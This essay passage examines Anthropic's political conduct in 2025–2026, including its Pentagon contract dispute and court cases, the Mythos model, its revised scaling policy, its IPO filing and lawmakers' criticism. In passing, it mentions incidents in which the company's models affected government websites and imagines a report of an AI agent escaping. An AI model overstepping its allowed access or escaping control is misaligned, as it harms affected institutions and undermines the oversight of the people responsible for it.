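### TechNet and the private complaints

*What is up with Anthropic's public communications?*, a forum post written during the fight over SB 1047, criticizes Anthropic for joining TechNet, a trade association that opposed the bill. A company might join such a group for help with taxes or immigration, and Anthropic later took the opposite side from TechNet on the Illinois audit law. Still, a member's fees help pay for lobbying against bills it says it supports.

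The same post accuses Anthropic's policy team of advocating almost nothing beyond voluntary commitments and optional tests. That was fair in early 2024 but is now out of date, because the company has endorsed binding laws in California and Illinois.

The claim that Anthropic opposes regulation more in private is harder to judge. One participant in a forum debate reported hearing from a surprisingly large number of people at AI policy groups, none of them named, that Anthropic's policy work did more harm than good. People who work with legislators would be well placed to know, and they have good reasons not to criticize a powerful company openly. But outsiders can't tell whether these people saw Anthropic weaken a bill or heard about it from each other. Unnamed sources alone justify little more than asking Anthropic to publish its private requests.

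### The fight with the Pentagon

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million whose terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused in February 2026, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede", as Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports. Trump called the people at Anthropic "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which meant military contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department. The government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

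The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first designation. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports her finding that officials had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing the government. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law applies to what Anthropic does, which includes building restrictions into Claude. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, considers a rehearing likely.

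Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has confirmed the figure. The company could afford this. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue, and in November the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts might have given in.

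This is good evidence that Anthropic will give something up for a principle. It is weaker evidence about safety policy, because the dispute was over what the military could do with Claude, not what the law should require of developers. The dispute also gave opponents a new way to use the company's warnings against it. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump has cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier AI to support the Pentagon's case.

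Anthropic has also criticized exports of AI chips. At a Washington summit in September 2025, Amodei said chips might be America's only advantage over China in AI, while the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan described the race with China as a "business strategy" (Axios, 2025). Asking for stricter export controls may have reduced the White House's goodwill toward Anthropic, but the controls would also hold back its Chinese competitors, so the Pentagon dispute is much better evidence of sacrifice.

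### What brought Anthropic back

In April 2026, while Anthropic was suing the government, it announced its Mythos model, and Amodei went to the White House to discuss it. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that Mythos "threw Washington for a loop" and that leaders across the government were spooked by what the newest models could do. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Mythos "a separate national security moment". He still called Anthropic itself a risk, and did so again in November, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays his CNBC interviews.

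Anthropic had not become more agreeable between February and April, so Mythos's capability better explains the invitation. Anthropic's years of briefings may have helped officials understand Mythos, but the briefings had not protected the company from the Pentagon.

If a developer can get a seat just by having a strong enough model, it can be blunt without losing that seat. Amodei had dinner with Trump in late September, about two weeks after publicly calling on the industry to slow down and within days of the appeals court's ruling. Clark's approach of winning goodwill by helping every official who asked may have made more sense in 2023, when Anthropic's models were weaker.

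A seat did not guarantee that officials would take the company's advice. Weeks after Mythos appeared, disagreement within the administration had slowed early talk of federal safety reviews. In June the Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch both off for all customers until the department relented. The government had in effect used a power close to step 4 on the scale of strictness, without a law written for that purpose. Its actions also changed the companies' position. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that AI executives then began asking for formal rules because they found the improvised ones worse than anything Biden had proposed.

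### Staying at the frontier

A developer whose seat depends on its models has to keep up with its rivals. Anthropic put a rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy into effect in the same week of February that it defied the Pentagon. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish risk reports and a roadmap of its safety goals.

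Anthropic reasoned that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would carry on and the world might end up less safe. This view is common in the industry. By July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), leading developers agreed that progress might soon have to slow but that no lab could realistically slow down alone. Critics took the revision as proof that a voluntary pledge lasts only until keeping it hurts the company.

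Anthropic's reason is a good one if its rivals would carry on, but it was just as good in 2023, when the company made the pledge. Dropping the pledge also weakened Anthropic as an advocate. Anthropic could once have asked Congress to hold every developer to a promise it had already made itself, but now it has to ask for a rule stricter than the one it follows. A company can sincerely want a limit that it would accept only if everyone else had to accept it too, but that position is harder to explain to a skeptical senator.

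Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic told them in the prospectus it filed in October that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also listed its safety stance as a business risk that could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

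Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who supported SB 1047, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentioned existential risk too briefly in its prospectus and played down what it would sacrifice for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal business. A prospectus is weak evidence either way, because companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits.

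His financial details are more revealing. The founders keep control through a special class of shares, so outside investors can't easily vote to abandon the mission. But Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power and has $131 billion on hand, so it needs its revenue to keep growing. It also told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own AI research. An enforced slowdown would threaten both the revenue growth and the faster research.

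### Four roles for one company

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, foresaw some of these conflicts before the Pentagon dispute began. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, he assumes that Anthropic must remain a frontier developer because nobody would listen to it otherwise. He thinks the company is also trying to be a neutral authority on what AI is doing, an advocate for particular policies, and a "political renegade" that keeps its distance from Trump.

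These roles interfere with each other. Suppose Anthropic reports that criminals used Claude in a cyberattack. Skeptics who know that the company wants transparency laws will suspect it of publishing only its most alarming cases, even if it reported everything honestly. The company then has a reason to publish something more alarming to overcome their doubts, which makes the skeptics more suspicious. If the company also looks like an ally of the Democrats, Republicans can dismiss the report without reading it.

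Leicht would keep the role of neutral authority and cut back on the other two. Many groups can lobby, but only a developer can see a near miss inside its own systems and tell the public. He doubts that Anthropic's endorsements achieve much, since its compromise didn't save SB 1047, and SB 53 would probably have passed without its support. He expects future AI laws to pass "as victory in a fight", with little need for a company to mediate.

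He was right about the politics. He guessed that Anthropic might fund a campaign group on the safety side and make more enemies as a result, and it did fund one. He also noted that the company had not yet lost government contracts over its stance, but it did a few months later.

Mythos is a problem for Leicht's main argument. An administration that considered Anthropic hostile still took the model seriously, probably because others could check whether the security flaws it found were real. The discount he describes should therefore apply mostly to claims that outsiders can't check. The Illinois audit law doesn't fit his prediction either, since it passed almost unanimously with support from Anthropic and OpenAI.

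Giving up lobbying would not make Anthropic look neutral either, because it would still be selling the product it reports on. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the calls for a slowdown might have more to do with Anthropic and OpenAI's heavy spending than with safety. People who think this would have the same reason for suspicion if Anthropic closed its policy office.

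### Politicians lose patience

By October 2026, politicians in both parties were tired of AI executives. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) sums up their message as "please shut up", though none of the people quoted put it that way. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said the industry was "tripping over their own shoelaces" in explaining AI's value to the public. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had written to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said nobody could trust billionaires to make the decisions that keep people safe.

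These complaints call for different remedies. Moreno would be happier if Amodei stopped issuing warnings. Khanna wants executives to have less power over the decisions, which Amodei's silence would not achieve. A developer that heard only "shut up" might drop the warnings and keep the private meetings, which is the worst combination for widening the range of acceptable policy.

The administration most recently complained that Anthropic had said too little. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without disclosing incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on October 8 and then published a blog post on a Friday evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Axios. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies after completing its reviews. The accusation comes from an unnamed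 official, and whether it is fair depends on how much Amodei knew at the time. If he knew enough to mention the incidents, he did not tell the person who most needed to know about the kind of problem a developer is best placed to report.

Anthropic also confused lawmakers with a bill of its own. The bill would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had said it would accept only in exchange for rigorous federal rules. It also defined a catastrophic incident as one that caused at least 50 deaths, which drew a backlash, although landmark state laws contain similar provisions. One of Anthropic's senior policy officials then walked back parts of the bill, which increased the distrust.

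Some of the impatience arises because the companies risk little by asking for a lot. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* points out that they can propose sweeping policies that Congress will probably ignore, and later claim to have warned everyone. In the same article, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, says politicians claim to lead but usually follow the voters. Overton believed this too. If they are right, a developer gains little by softening its message to keep officials comfortable, because the voters who could change the officials' positions aren't part of those conversations.

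### What to say and what to leave to others

A developer is most credible when it reports facts about its own models that damage its business and that others can verify. A report that one of its agents escaped is a good example, provided the company makes it promptly and lets government testers see the records. A developer can also say with some authority that it could comply with a proposed law, as Anthropic did for SB 1047, because it would bear the consequences if it were wrong.

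A developer has much less credibility on rules that would affect its competitors, such as where to set a size threshold or whether companies may coordinate a slowdown. In Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech Bros 'Regulate Themselves'*, Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future accepts that the executives' warnings deserve attention, but she wants lawmakers to turn to independent experts, researchers and affected communities when deciding what to do.

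House Speaker Mike Johnson drew the opposite conclusion that same weekend, saying that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building AI and that any regulation had to be a partnership with the industry. Politicians can thus use developers' expertise as an excuse to leave the rules to developers. A company that wants a binding law should publicly disagree and say that Congress is able to write one.

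Forecasts of extinction and the case for banning superintelligence should come mainly from people outside AI developers. Nobody can check such a forecast in advance, and a company may profit from making the AI it sells sound immensely powerful. Academics and former employees like Jacob Coxon have less to gain.

But a developer can't leave the subject to them entirely, because legislators will ask whether it agrees. If it avoids the question, they may conclude that the people who know the technology best aren't worried. It doesn't have to argue for a ban at every meeting, but when a senator asks what Congress should do about AI, the developer's answer should include the dangers its staff worry about most.
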